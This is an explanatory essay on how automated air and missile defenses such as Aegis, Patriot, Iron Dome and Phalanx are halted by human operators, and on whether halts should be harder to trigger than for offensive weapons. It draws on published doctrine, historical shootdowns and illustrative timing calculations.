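# Should automated air and missile defenses be harder to halt than offensive weapons?

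## Why stopping is usually made easier than launching, and why defenses may differ

Air and missile defenses find, track and shoot down incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets, shells and drones. An attack often leaves people too little time to do this by hand, so computers do much of the work, and in some systems they can do all of it, from first detection to firing. Someone must still be able to stop the system. Here, a halt means any order, switch or mode change that stops an automated weapon from starting or continuing engagements. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from assignment to hit or miss.

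Armed forces normally let many people stop a use of force but few people start one. This stop-launch asymmetry exists because a needless shot can kill someone, while a needless stop usually causes only a short delay. A needless stop may do more harm when the weapon is an interceptor, a missile built to destroy another missile, because halting the interceptor does not halt the missile already on its way.

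### Cease-fire on the range

Military firing ranges make it easier to stop firing than to start. *Range Safety* (2025), the joint U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps regulation for live-fire training, requires three parties to agree before firing begins. The officer in charge decides whether it is safe to fire. The range safety officer, who normally has no other job during the exercise, checks the weapons, the ammunition and the danger zone. Range operations, the office that runs the complex, gives the final clearance. Stopping takes only one person, because the safety officer must order an immediate cease-fire when any unsafe condition occurs.

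Some installations let more people call a cease-fire. The West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* gives that power to anyone who sees an unsafe act. Fort Moore MWR's *Range Rules* gives it to everyone, and the shooters then wait for instructions from the safety officer, so a bystander can stop the firing but can't restart it. Fort Knox (2025) requires anyone who sees an unsafe act to take immediate action to correct it.

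All this works because a firing range has a safe state, in which the machine does no harm and nothing depends on it. The shooters put their rifles on safe and the targets stay where they are. A false halt, which stops a system that is working properly and is needed, wastes some training time.

The Army and Marine Corps regulation also covers air defenses, including the Patriot missile system and the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. When a Patriot crew fires at a practice target, a safety officer must therefore stop the firing if anything looks unsafe, and a senior safety officer supervises. For deployed units in combat, though, the regulation is only advisory. The launcher and crew may be the same, but in combat something may be coming at them, and then stopping no longer leaves them safe.

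### Missiles in silos

Nuclear missiles look like the strongest case for making a weapon easy to stop, and the US procedure makes them hard to launch. Only the president can order a launch. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes the remaining steps, based on interviews with officers of the Air Force's 90th Missile Wing, which operates Minuteman III intercontinental missiles. The two-officer crew in an underground launch control center first enables the missile with a code, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol. Both officers then turn their keys and switches at the same time, which sends the missile one "launch vote." A launch requires two votes from two separate crews.

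The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes an older procedure in which the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both keys alone. The second vote could come from another launch center or an airborne command center, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* also explains.

Stopping takes fewer people than launching, but the stop is weaker than a cease-fire on a firing range. Wiese reports that a single crew can try to inhibit a launch, but several other crews can then override it. One crew can perhaps delay an authorized launch, but it can't veto one. Adkins, in *ICBM Command and Control*, describes squadrons of five launch centers and 50 silos, in which any center can monitor and command any silo, so a crew trying to stop a launch faces four others that can command the same silos.

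Adkins also describes a purer form of the asymmetry in the same network. When one center remotely sends new data to a missile, a second center continually cross-checks the transmission, and any mismatch aborts it.

The always/never dilemma, which the political scientist Peter Feaver set out in his work on the command of nuclear weapons, explains why someone would design a way to overrule a stop. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, but measures that serve one demand tend to hurt the other. A lock, for example, makes an unauthorized launch less likely but can also prevent an authorized one. In Wiese's account, Air Force officers use "positive control" for the ability to launch when the president orders it, whatever the obstacles, and "nuclear surety" for the ability to prevent any launch without that order. The rule of two votes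 mainly serves surety, and the override serves positive control. Personnel screening serves both, since it aims to weed out people who might launch without an order as well as people who might not turn the key when ordered.

The demand that weapons always launch when ordered has sometimes far outweighed the demand that they never launch without authorization. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, argues that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair's evidence is hard to reconcile with that denial. The 1973 technical manual has the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. A code that every crew knows doesn't delay a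 launch the president has ordered, but it can't stop a rogue crew either. In 1977 the Air Force installed panels that needed a code from higher authority. According to Blair, it did so because commanders wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty and needed a technical substitute for that person's oversight.

The dilemma also applies to defenses. For an air defense battery, "always" means firing at every real attack within reach, and "never" means not firing at an airliner or committing fratricide (hitting one's own or an ally's aircraft or other forces). A halt that anyone can trigger helps prevent these mistaken shots, while one that is hard to trigger helps ensure that the battery fires at real attacks.

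Defenses can have much less time to act, however. According to the National Park Service, a Minuteman crew would have finished its work in under five minutes, and the missiles would then have flown for about half an hour. An offensive launch delayed by five minutes can, in most circumstances, still go ahead. If an incoming missile is one minute away, the same delay means the interceptor launches after the missile has arrived.

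### How much the defenses do alone

How a halt works depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds and tracks targets and proposes an engagement, but a person must approve it before anything fires. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. A weapon is operator-supervised if it selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can intervene, so a defense in automatic mode qualifies only while its crew is watching and able to stop it.

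Operator inaction has opposite effects in these modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who is confused, distracted or dead has much the same effect as a halt, because the system doesn't get approval to fire. In automatic mode, the system can fire without that operator doing anything. The commander's choice of mode therefore partly determines how hard the weapon is to stop, before anyone uses a switch or gives a fire control order.

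Four systems recur in arguments about this, and they differ in what they protect and in how much they do without a person.

Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, protects those ships and the aircraft carriers and amphibious transports that sail with them. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) lists airborne, surface, submarine and ballistic missile threats among Aegis's targets, and describes automation that cuts the time from detection to engagement to seconds. It says operators still select the weapon, while the computer calculates timing and intercept points. Aegis is also used in Tomahawk cruise missile strikes, so it is not purely defensive.

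In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, explains that the system could in theory run fully autonomously and that crews choose how far to trust it. Crews keep what he calls "command by negation," meaning the system proceeds unless they say no. He also says that events move so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop." His account is decent evidence of what Aegis can do but weak evidence of how crews run it, because a manufacturer has an interest in customers trusting its automation.

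Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense, and it protects bases, troops and cities. According to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, the system targets ballistic and cruise missiles, aircraft and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find something to strike. In semi-automatic mode, engagements are nearly autonomous, and only the final launch decision needs a person. One officer approves the target and checks it against the rules of engagement, and an assistant gives the launch command. Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the crew's only role is to stop a shot.

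Iron Dome protects Israeli towns and bases, mainly against short-range rockets and shells. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system often doesn't fire because the rocket is heading for open ground. By most public accounts, a soldier still approves the launches and has only seconds to do it.

Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that serves as a warship's last layer of defense against incoming weapons that have got past everything else. In automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them without human intervention. A land-based version defends bases against rockets and mortar shells.

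### The inversion claim

Put the asymmetry next to these systems and an objection suggests itself. Perhaps the usual rule is backwards for defenses, and a halt should be harder to trigger for them than it is for offensive weapons. This is the inversion claim. The argument for it has four premises:

1. An attacker who halts an attack can resume it later.
2. A defender who halts a defense lets harm through.
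3. That harm falls on people who did not choose the risk.
4. The defender cannot recover the time lost.

None of these is silly, but they are not equally strong.

Resuming an attack is easy when the target stays put. If someone calls off a strike on a bridge today, the bridge will probably still be there tomorrow. Resuming is much harder when the target moves, or when the attack is itself protecting someone. If artillery is firing to save a platoon that the enemy has pinned down, a halt also lets harm through, even though artillery is ordinarily classed as an offensive weapon. Nuclear missiles in silos present a similar problem, since an enemy strike may destroy them before anyone can resume a launch. This suggests that the dividing line is whether someone is under attack at that moment, and that "defensive" and "offensive" are only rough labels for it.

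Halting a defense lets harm through only if something harmful is on its way and the defense would have stopped it. The radar contact may be a friendly aircraft, in which case the halt prevents harm. The interceptor may also fail. According to CSIS, Patriot's warhead sometimes failed to destroy incoming missiles completely in the 1991 Gulf War, and later studies could not settle how well the system had done overall. Studies of the 2003 invasion of Iraq found Patriot largely effective, so the premise that halting a defense lets harm through has become stronger as interceptors have improved. But it applies only during an attack, and most batteries spend most of their time waiting.

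The point about people who did not choose the risk has emotional force, but I suspect most skeptics would reply that it adds surprisingly little to the argument.

People who did not choose their risk deserve protection, but halting a weapon can protect some of them and endanger others. Residents of a town under Iron Dome did not choose to have rockets fired at them. Passengers on an airliner that strays near a battery did not choose their risk either, and an easy halt protects them. An easy halt also protects civilians near the target of an offensive strike, which is a large part of why armed forces want strikes to be easy to stop. Some defenses protect people who did accept some danger, such as sailors on an Aegis destroyer, who accepted it when they enlisted.

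Lost time is the strongest of the four reasons defenses may differ. When the whole sequence from detection to firing takes seconds, even a brief halt can make a defense miss its only chance to intercept, whereas a bomber crew that turns back by mistake can fly again the next day. But a wrong shot, such as one that brings down an airliner, is just as irreversible as a missed interception.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. The premises about defenses describe only the harm from false halts. They leave out missed halts, where the system is not halted even though it is about to hit, or is hitting, the wrong target. Making halts harder to trigger should produce fewer false halts and more missed ones, so the conclusion needs a further premise about how the two errors compare in frequency and harm. Someone could accept all four premises and still want a Patriot battery beside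 a busy air corridor to be easy to halt.

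## How air defenses are halted today

Commanders and crews can halt an air defense in several ways, from an order that covers a whole region to a key in one ship's control room. Most of the public detail is American, because the US armed forces publish many of their manuals.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

The widest control is the weapons control status, which sets what units in a given area may shoot at. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the manual that the US services share for countering aircraft and missiles, defines three:

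- Weapons free: units may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight, the normal status: units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defense or when the proper higher authority orders it.

Air defenses may fire on an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight," so switching from free to tight partly halts them. "Weapons hold" comes closest to a full halt.

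The area air defense commander, who usually also runs the air campaign, sets the status and can delegate that power to subordinate commanders. The status can differ between weapons, between blocks of airspace, and between aircraft and ballistic missiles. A commander could put the Patriot batteries beside a busy air corridor on hold against aircraft while still letting them fire at ballistic missiles.

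US forces generally announce the weapons control status by voice and chat, not over the data links that connect the weapons' computers. When a general declares weapons hold, a battery in automatic mode stops only once its crew has acted on the order.

Under the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual for air and missile defense, a unit that has lost all contact with headquarters keeps fighting by switching to "autonomous operations." This means that the unit's own commander takes full responsibility for firing, within the existing rules and the last status received. The term does not refer to automation. Presumably, the unit keeps fighting because an enemy could otherwise switch off a defense by jamming its radios.

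The rules for air raid warnings also let more people put the defense on alert than stand it down. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regional commanders may raise the warning level above the one the area commander set, but may not lower it. This is roughly the reverse of a firing range, where anyone can call a ceasefire. A higher warning level doesn't authorize anyone to fire, though.

### Cease fire and hold fire

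Fire control orders are narrower, and commanders use them case by case during a battle. "Cease fire," also called "cease engagement," directs a unit to stop the firing sequence against a designated target, whereas on a rifle range it stops everybody. The unit may keep tracking the target, and any interceptor already in flight may go on to hit it. The U.S. Army normally uses the order to keep two weapons from shooting at the same target, so its main purpose is to save interceptors.

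"Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from intercepting. Commanders use it mainly to protect friendly or neutral aircraft. A "cease fire" order might not save the pilot of such an aircraft, because it allows the crew to let a missile already in flight continue.

Patriot and THAAD (a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude) have an extra order, "engage hold." It stops the system from automatically engaging one specified target but leaves the system in automatic mode against everything else. Interceptors already in flight continue. This is the most selective halt in the manuals, but the Army uses it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target.

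The area air defense commander has the authority to give these orders and can delegate it down to the tactical level. How much a missing order matters depends on the mode of control, which is a rule about headquarters rather than a weapon setting. Under centralized control, a fire unit must ask headquarters for permission to engage, so it doesn't fire if headquarters doesn't answer. Under decentralized control, headquarters monitors the unit and intervenes only by exception, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft. A crew makes much the same choice one level down when it selects semi-automatic or automatic mode.

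Someone also has to give the order to stop. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at US Navy jets in 2024, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want commanders to delegate the authority to engage ballistic missiles to the lowest practical level, because there is so little time. The exception is the interceptors that defend the United States itself against long-range missiles, which need positive direction from someone to whom the president has delegated the authority.

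### Aegis: doctrine statements and a key

Aegis crews write many of their system's firing rules themselves, in the form of doctrine statements. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes these as definitions of automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A ship can have many doctrine statements, and the crew can switch them on singly or in groups.

Scharre (2018), who visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, gives the fullest public account in *Army of None*. He describes four Aegis settings. In Manual, people direct each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire. In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before anything launches. Only Auto-Special is fully automatic, firing unless someone stops it.

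The settings can differ by threat. A captain might use Auto SM for aircraft, where a mistake could kill friendly forces or passengers, and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. Officers and senior enlisted sailors start drafting the statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. Only the captain can activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain has delegated this power in writing to the tactical action officer (the officer fighting the ship on that watch).

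By default, Aegis doesn't fire automatically. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training center, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no active doctrine, as long as he had tested it and had it ready. He would also group the doctrine statements for a mass attack so that one button activated them all. Deactivating a statement is a fairly mild halt, because it ends the automatic firing the statement allowed but leaves the crew able to fire by hand.

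The fire inhibit switch can block every launch, whatever the doctrine statements allow. When its key is removed or the switch shows red, no voltage can reach the weapons. Turning the key to the right turns the light green and enables the weapons to fire. Crews also use the switch for testing. When they arrive in a region, they activate their doctrine with the switch at red to see whether local traffic would have triggered it.

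In the simulator, Galluch's team ran an engagement in each setting. Each time, the tactical action officer turned the key to green only for the shot, then straight back to red. Even in Auto-Special, a person had to act before the "automatic" system could fire. In a final run, the team launched a missile and aborted it with a button, and the missile disappeared from the radar a few seconds later.

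The man in charge of the training ran that demonstration for a visitor in a simulator. It is good evidence of what the Navy teaches, but it doesn't show whether a tired crew under attack turns the key back to red after every shot. Doing so in a raid by many missiles would make little sense, since the point of Auto-Special is to fire again quickly. Some evidence from real operations suggests that an interceptor can be stopped after launch. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a missile Gettysburg fired at a second Navy jet deactivated before impact.

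Scharre calls Aegis "a dangerous dog kept on a tight leash," with the crew as the leash. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he objects to people who treat Aegis as proof that armed forces already accept unsupervised weapons. He argues that the real equivalent of an unsupervised weapon would be to set the ship to Auto-Special, turn it toward enemy territory and have everybody get off.

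### Patriot: two modes and a launcher switch

A Patriot battery's controls are in one truck-mounted shelter, the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), this is the only manned part of the battery during an air battle. Two operators at consoles control up to eight launchers by radio data link. They choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures and can override the automatic mode. The engage and override buttons are directly in front of the operator (Bertuccelli, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, 2004), so an override is physically easy.

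The 1987 manual predates Patriot's ability to hit ballistic missiles, which the Army began adding in 1988. Since then the Army has handled ballistic missiles and aircraft separately. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, which predates the Army's 2020 manual, directs crews to fight ballistic missiles in a dedicated automatic mode, because the operator has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. People are usually more involved in engaging aircraft. Under the 2020 manual, Patriot crews typically engage aircraft on orders that the engagement authority sends by voice and data link.

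Besides time, the split reflects how easily each target can be identified. Friendly and enemy forces may fly the same type of aircraft, so they are hard to tell apart. A ballistic missile has a distinctive flight path, and the Army bases its rules for engaging one on that path. An automatic mode is therefore less likely to make a mistake with ballistic missiles, but it still can if the radar reports one that doesn't exist.

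In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) doubts that Patriot's automatic mode leaves people much control. He is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of how its crews stay alert. He calls the mode "mostly an all-or-none" one, because operators can let the system run or stop it but have few ways to influence the engagement logic in between. His early research suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the mode.

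In 2003, after Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet, commanders improvised a way to halt it. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The radar and computer kept working, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Commanders apparently wanted someone to check again before each shot.

The idea was reasonable, but if the system is in automatic mode and already has a target, "bring your launchers to ready" is in effect an order to fire. A battalion officer gave that order, which Hawley says was meant only as preparation, and a battery shot down a US Navy F-18.

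Turning the Aegis key to green with Auto-Special active likewise releases a shot at any target that qualifies. But the Aegis officer who turns the key works in the same room as the people who activated the doctrine. Patriot's halt is less safe because the officer at a battalion's control station, which may be many kilometers from the batteries, can forget or never learn which mode they are in.

Patriot crews can also abort an interceptor in flight. Putting launchers on standby wouldn't stop an interceptor already in the air, because the radar and computer guide it after launch.

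### Iron Dome: where accounts conflict

Israel has not published a manual for Iron Dome like the American ones, so the system's controls are harder to describe with confidence. It is fairly clear that, before firing, people decide which areas the battery defends and the system calculates whether a rocket will land in one of them. Letting a rocket fall on open ground isn't a halt, since the system is working as intended and remains ready to engage the next one.

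Public accounts conflict on whether a soldier must approve each interception. In most of them, the system proposes an interception and a soldier approves it. In others, the battery can fire by itself and the soldier intervenes only to stop it. Both could be accurate if the battery has two modes, as Patriot does. Alternatively, some writers may use "automatic" loosely for a system that does everything except give the final approval.

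A soldier who must approve each launch can halt Iron Dome by doing nothing, whereas one who can only intervene has to notice an error and act on it in a few seconds.

### Phalanx: standby, manual and automatic

Phalanx has the simplest controls of the four. In standby, the gun has power but does not search for targets or fire. In manual, it searches, tracks and recommends a target, and a sailor must press the button to fire. In automatic, it does everything, including firing, until someone stops it.

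Crews can easily put a gun in standby and forget that they have done so. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Stark was in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987. Halting the gun prevents further firing but can't recall shells already in the air.

On land, rockets and small drones arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission to fire, so the U.S. Army delegates these engagements to the lowest level that the rules allow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally leave command of this mission to the operations center of the base under attack, generally outside the centralized air defense network. To protect friendly aircraft, the Army relies heavily on early warning and on airspace plans that coordinate flights with the guns. This makes sense because there would also be little time to order a halt, so it is better to keep friendly aircraft out of the line of fire in the first place.

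### The self-defense exception

On paper, existing halts already spare part of the defense, because a unit may defend itself even under weapons hold. The U.S. Army makes self-defense part of every weapons control procedure and requires commanders at all levels to do whatever is necessary to protect their forces from air or missile attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that under weapons free or tight, a unit may normally engage any missile that directly threatens it, friendly or hostile.

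A hold order allows air defense crews to defend themselves but may not allow them to defend others, which matters most to the argument that defenses should be harder to halt than offensive weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory that explains joint doctrine without adding to it, warns that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others." Special instructions for each operation normally settle whether it does. A Patriot battery under hold may therefore shoot at a missile diving toward its own radar but, depending on those instructions, have to let through a missile heading for a town. The argument for making defenses harder to halt rests partly on harm to people who did not choose the risk, and the self-defense exception protects those people less reliably than it protects soldiers.

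In practice, it can be hard to separate a battery's defense of itself from its defense of other assets. The U.S. Army's older Patriot manual advises placing batteries as close as possible to what they protect, because interception works better there, so a missile aimed at an airfield may also threaten the battery. It also advises planners to try to reserve at least four interceptors suited to ballistic missiles in each battery for self-defense, in case the enemy attacks in more than one wave.

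Higher commanders can also withdraw the self-defense exception. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. The restriction is hard to reconcile with the manuals, which call self-defense an inherent right, and it shows how easily a headquarters can halt a whole force by order. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

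A captain who has the right to fire may also be unable to do so quickly. In the 1990s, the U.S. Navy introduced "weapon postures" after the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga accidentally hit a Turkish destroyer with missiles. Under the strictest posture, which the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Posture 3* describes for home ports and local waters, the captain keeps the firing devices and the ammunition is locked up. Undoing this could take several hours. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Postures & ROE*, from the same set of training slides, states that the postures don't restrict the captain's right of self-defense but may impede the ability to defend the ship.

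The Navy dealt with this by making the halt easy to lift. Captains were to raise their ship's readiness when they saw a threat and keep their superiors informed. According to the U.S. Navy's *Transition Between Weapon Postures*, no superior had ever overruled a captain who did so. More than 15 major weapons accidents and incidents still occurred after the weapon postures took effect, according to the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*.

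Proposals to apply these controls to other weapons can omit the self-defense exception. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece, suggests putting autonomous systems in crowded cities under weapons hold, which it describes as requiring a human to authorize each engagement. The US definition is looser because it lets a unit fire in self-defense without approval from above, and it does not bar the unit from using an automatic mode to do so.

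### Easy to trigger, but limited in effect

The few people at the controls of an air defense system can easily halt it. One officer can turn the Aegis key, and one operator can override Patriot. The published US rules for these controls do not require a second person to agree. But far fewer people can halt these systems than can halt shooting on a firing range. A sailor on deck who recognizes a friendly jet has to reach someone in the control room who can stop the missile.

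US forces have mostly limited what a halt stops rather than making halts harder to trigger. They do this through the self-defense exception and the rule that a unit keeps fighting when it loses contact. They have also made the most immediate halts quick to undo. An officer who wrongly turns the Aegis key to red can turn it back in a second, so requiring two people to turn it would prevent few harmful false halts and might cause crews to miss some necessary ones. The case for making halts harder is stronger where firing takes a long time to resume, or where a distant headquarters can impose a halt that the crew cannot lift.

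| Control | Scope | Who can use it | Effect on interceptors in flight | How firing resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | An area, or chosen weapons or threats within it | Area air defense commander or a delegate | None specified | New status or a specific order; self-defense normally needs neither |
| Cease fire or cease engagement | One target | Commander with delegated authority | They may continue | New order to engage |
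| Hold fire | Firing in an emergency | Commander with delegated authority | Crew must stop them if technically possible | New order to engage |
| Engage hold | One target, for Patriot or THAAD in automatic mode | Commander with delegated authority | They continue | Someone lifts the order |
| Deactivating Aegis doctrine | The threats that the statement covers | Captain, or tactical action officer with written authority | None | Crew reactivates the statement or fires by hand |
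| Aegis fire inhibit switch | All the ship's weapons | Tactical action officer | None; an abort is a separate step | Officer turns the key to green |
| In-flight abort | One interceptor | Aegis or Patriot crew | Destroys or disables it | Crew launches another, if there is time |
| Patriot semi-automatic mode | Targets that the system would otherwise engage automatically | Battery operators, under unit procedures | None | Operator approves each shot or restores automatic mode |
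| Patriot launchers on standby | The chosen launchers | Battery crew, often on battalion orders | None | Crew returns launchers to ready, which can fire at once in automatic mode |
| Withholding approval on Iron Dome | One interception | Operator, by most accounts | No reliable public account | Operator approves a launch |
| Phalanx standby or manual | One gun | The gun's crew | None; shells continue | Crew restores automatic mode, or fires by hand in manual |
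| Navy weapon posture 3 (1990s) | The ship's weapon systems | Operational commander; the captain can raise readiness | Not applicable | Crew reinstalls firing devices, which can take hours |

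## How many seconds a halt has, and whether a supervisor can use them

A halt can stop a wrong shot only if someone decides on it in time. The time available can be calculated from how far away the defenders first see the target, how fast it is coming and how long an interceptor takes to reach it. It is harder to know whether a person can use that time, but psychologists have studied real Patriot crews and run experiments on people who check a computer's work.

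### One interception, step by step

An interception begins when a radar detects something. The computer combines several radar returns into a track, which shows the object's course and speed. The system or its crew then identifies the object as hostile, friendly or neutral, and a person or the computer decides whether to fire. The interceptor launches, flies out and hits or misses. After a miss, there may be time to fire again.

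A missile that skims the sea toward a ship is a useful case to work through, because the curve of the Earth hides it until late in its flight. The ship's radar can see it only once it crosses the radar horizon, whose distance is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in meters. The formula comes from simple geometry. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. Radio waves bend slightly downward in the air, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, or about 8,500 km. That puts the horizon 4.12√h km away. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first see the missile when the two horizons touch.

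For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m, the radar horizon is about 28 km away. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in roughly 92 seconds. A supersonic missile at 850 m/s takes about 32 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time thinking. Armed forces keep most real timings secret, so the round numbers here are only for illustration. In this example, tracking and identifying the missile takes 10 seconds, and an interceptor leaves the ship 2 seconds after the order to fire. The interceptor averages 800 m/s and must hit the missile at least 2 km away to keep the wreckage from hitting the ship.

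Against the slower missile, the last useful order to fire comes 81 seconds after detection. Identification takes 10 of those seconds, so the crew has about 70 to decide. Against the faster missile, the last useful order comes at 26 seconds, which leaves about 16.

A crew that uses all of this time gets only one shot. If the ship instead fires as early as it can, takes 5 seconds to check each result and fires again after each miss, it gets four shots at the slower missile but still only one at the faster one. If a false halt begins at identification and lasts 20 seconds, the ship loses one of its four shots at the slower missile, or its only shot at the faster one. A ship can also fire two interceptors together to improve its odds.

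The best way to get more time is to detect the missile from farther away. Doubling the height of the ship's radar to 40 m adds about 26 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 m up has a horizon of about 235 km, which gives 13 minutes of warning at 300 m/s and more than four and a half minutes at 850 m/s. The ship may still be unable to fire much sooner, because some interceptors rely on the ship's own radar for guidance. But the crew has far longer to work out what the object is, if an aircraft is up, its radar is powerful enough and its data reach the ship.

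### Rockets and ballistic missiles

Short-range rockets leave about as little time as anti-ship missiles. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees would stay in the air for about √(2 × range ÷ 9.8) seconds, with the range in meters. That is 29 seconds at 4 km, 45 seconds at 10 km and 90 seconds at 40 km. A system such as Iron Dome has to track the rocket for part of that time to predict where it will land, and the interceptor needs some of the rest to reach the rocket.

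By the same formula, a ballistic missile with a range of 300 km flies for about four minutes, and one with a range of 1,000 km for about seven and a half. A battery near the target can use only the end of that flight. The 300 km missile comes down at about 1,700 m/s and covers its last 50 km in roughly 30 seconds. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to the people who use it, describes very short decision times against ballistic missiles. Its only actual figure comes from the 2003 engagement in which Patriot mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile homing on its radar. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide.

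If a distant sensor reports a ballistic missile's launch, commanders can use the minutes before a battery starts tracking it to warn friendly aircraft, check which mode each battery is in and change the mode if necessary. They can't yet judge the battery's own track of the missile, because there isn't one. Crews of interceptors that meet long-range missiles in space have more time, which is presumably one reason they can wait for direction from higher command.

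### The last moment for each halt

The table gives a timeline of the ship's two engagements and shows what a halt can achieve at each point. It assumes the ship fires as soon as it can, except in the row for the last useful order.

| Moment | 300 m/s missile | 850 m/s missile | What a halt can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the radar horizon | 0 s | 0 s | Prevent every launch |
| System identifies the missile | 10 s | 10 s | Prevent the first launch, if the crew acts within 2 s |
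| First interceptor launches | 12 s | 12 s | Abort the interceptor in flight, or prevent a second shot |
| First interceptor arrives | 34 s | 23 s | Prevent further shots |
| Last useful order to fire | 81 s | 26 s | Let the missile through, if the ship has not yet hit it |
| Missile reaches the ship | 92 s | 32 s | Affect only later targets |

In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew approves, so only an approval can come too late. In automatic mode, a crew that waits to see the system's identification has 2 seconds to veto the shot. The incoming missile's speed doesn't change this, because the veto window depends on how quickly the defense fires.

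Designers could lengthen this window by making the computer wait before each shot. Each second of waiting brings the point of interception closer to the ship by ab/(a + b) meters, where a and b are the speeds of the interceptor and the missile in meters per second. That is about 220 m for the slower missile and 410 m for the faster one. A five-second pause would move the first interception of the faster missile from about 8.5 km away to 6.4 km, a modest loss of distance for a chance to catch a mistake.

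When many missiles arrive together, an operator may not have time to judge them all. An operator who needs 5 seconds per target can judge three supersonic missiles in the 16 seconds available. If eight arrive at once, the other five go unjudged. The system fires at those five in automatic mode and lets them through in semi-automatic mode.

After launch, the crew may still be able to abort the interceptor in flight. In the ship example, the first interceptor flies for about 22 seconds toward the slower missile and 11 toward the faster one. An interceptor fired at the last useful moment flies for only two or three seconds, which is too short for anyone to reconsider.

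The operator also needs a reason to abort, having just approved the shot or let it happen. A pilot might shout over the radio, or an aircraft might finally answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, but often nothing new arrives in those seconds. When Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer who had not terminated the engagement after launch, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The crew had fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the target, found the jet instead. He doubts the crew knew for certain that it was engaging an aircraft.

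A mistaken abort is harder to repair than a mistaken pause, because the ship has lost an interceptor as well as time. If the crew in the supersonic example wrongly aborts at 18 seconds, it has about eight seconds to realize the mistake and fire a replacement that can still hit the missile.

Once the interceptor arrives, or once a gun's shells are in the air, a halt can protect only the next target. That may still save lives, because friendly jets often fly in pairs and a battery that has misidentified one may well misidentify the other.

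### Halting in advance

A supervisor therefore often can't veto each shot in time, particularly in automatic mode or during a large raid. The alternative is a standing halt, which a commander or crew imposes before any particular target appears and keeps in force until someone lifts it. "Weapons hold" applies one to a whole area, and putting launchers on standby applies one to a single battery. A standing halt can work even when an engagement lasts only seconds, because it is already in force when the engagement begins.

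The drawback of a standing halt is that the commander has to decide with less information. In the morning, a commander may know the day's flight plans and have some intelligence about a possible attack. An operator looking at a track in the afternoon knows its speed, height and heading, and whether it has answered the identification signal. Those details can't affect the decision to fire unless somebody can lift the halt fast enough.

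Commanders can make a halt conditional, for example by holding fire against aircraft but not missiles. This works only if the computer has classified the track correctly. In both 2003 shootdowns, Patriot classified a friendly jet as a missile, so a hold that covered only aircraft would probably not have saved either jet.

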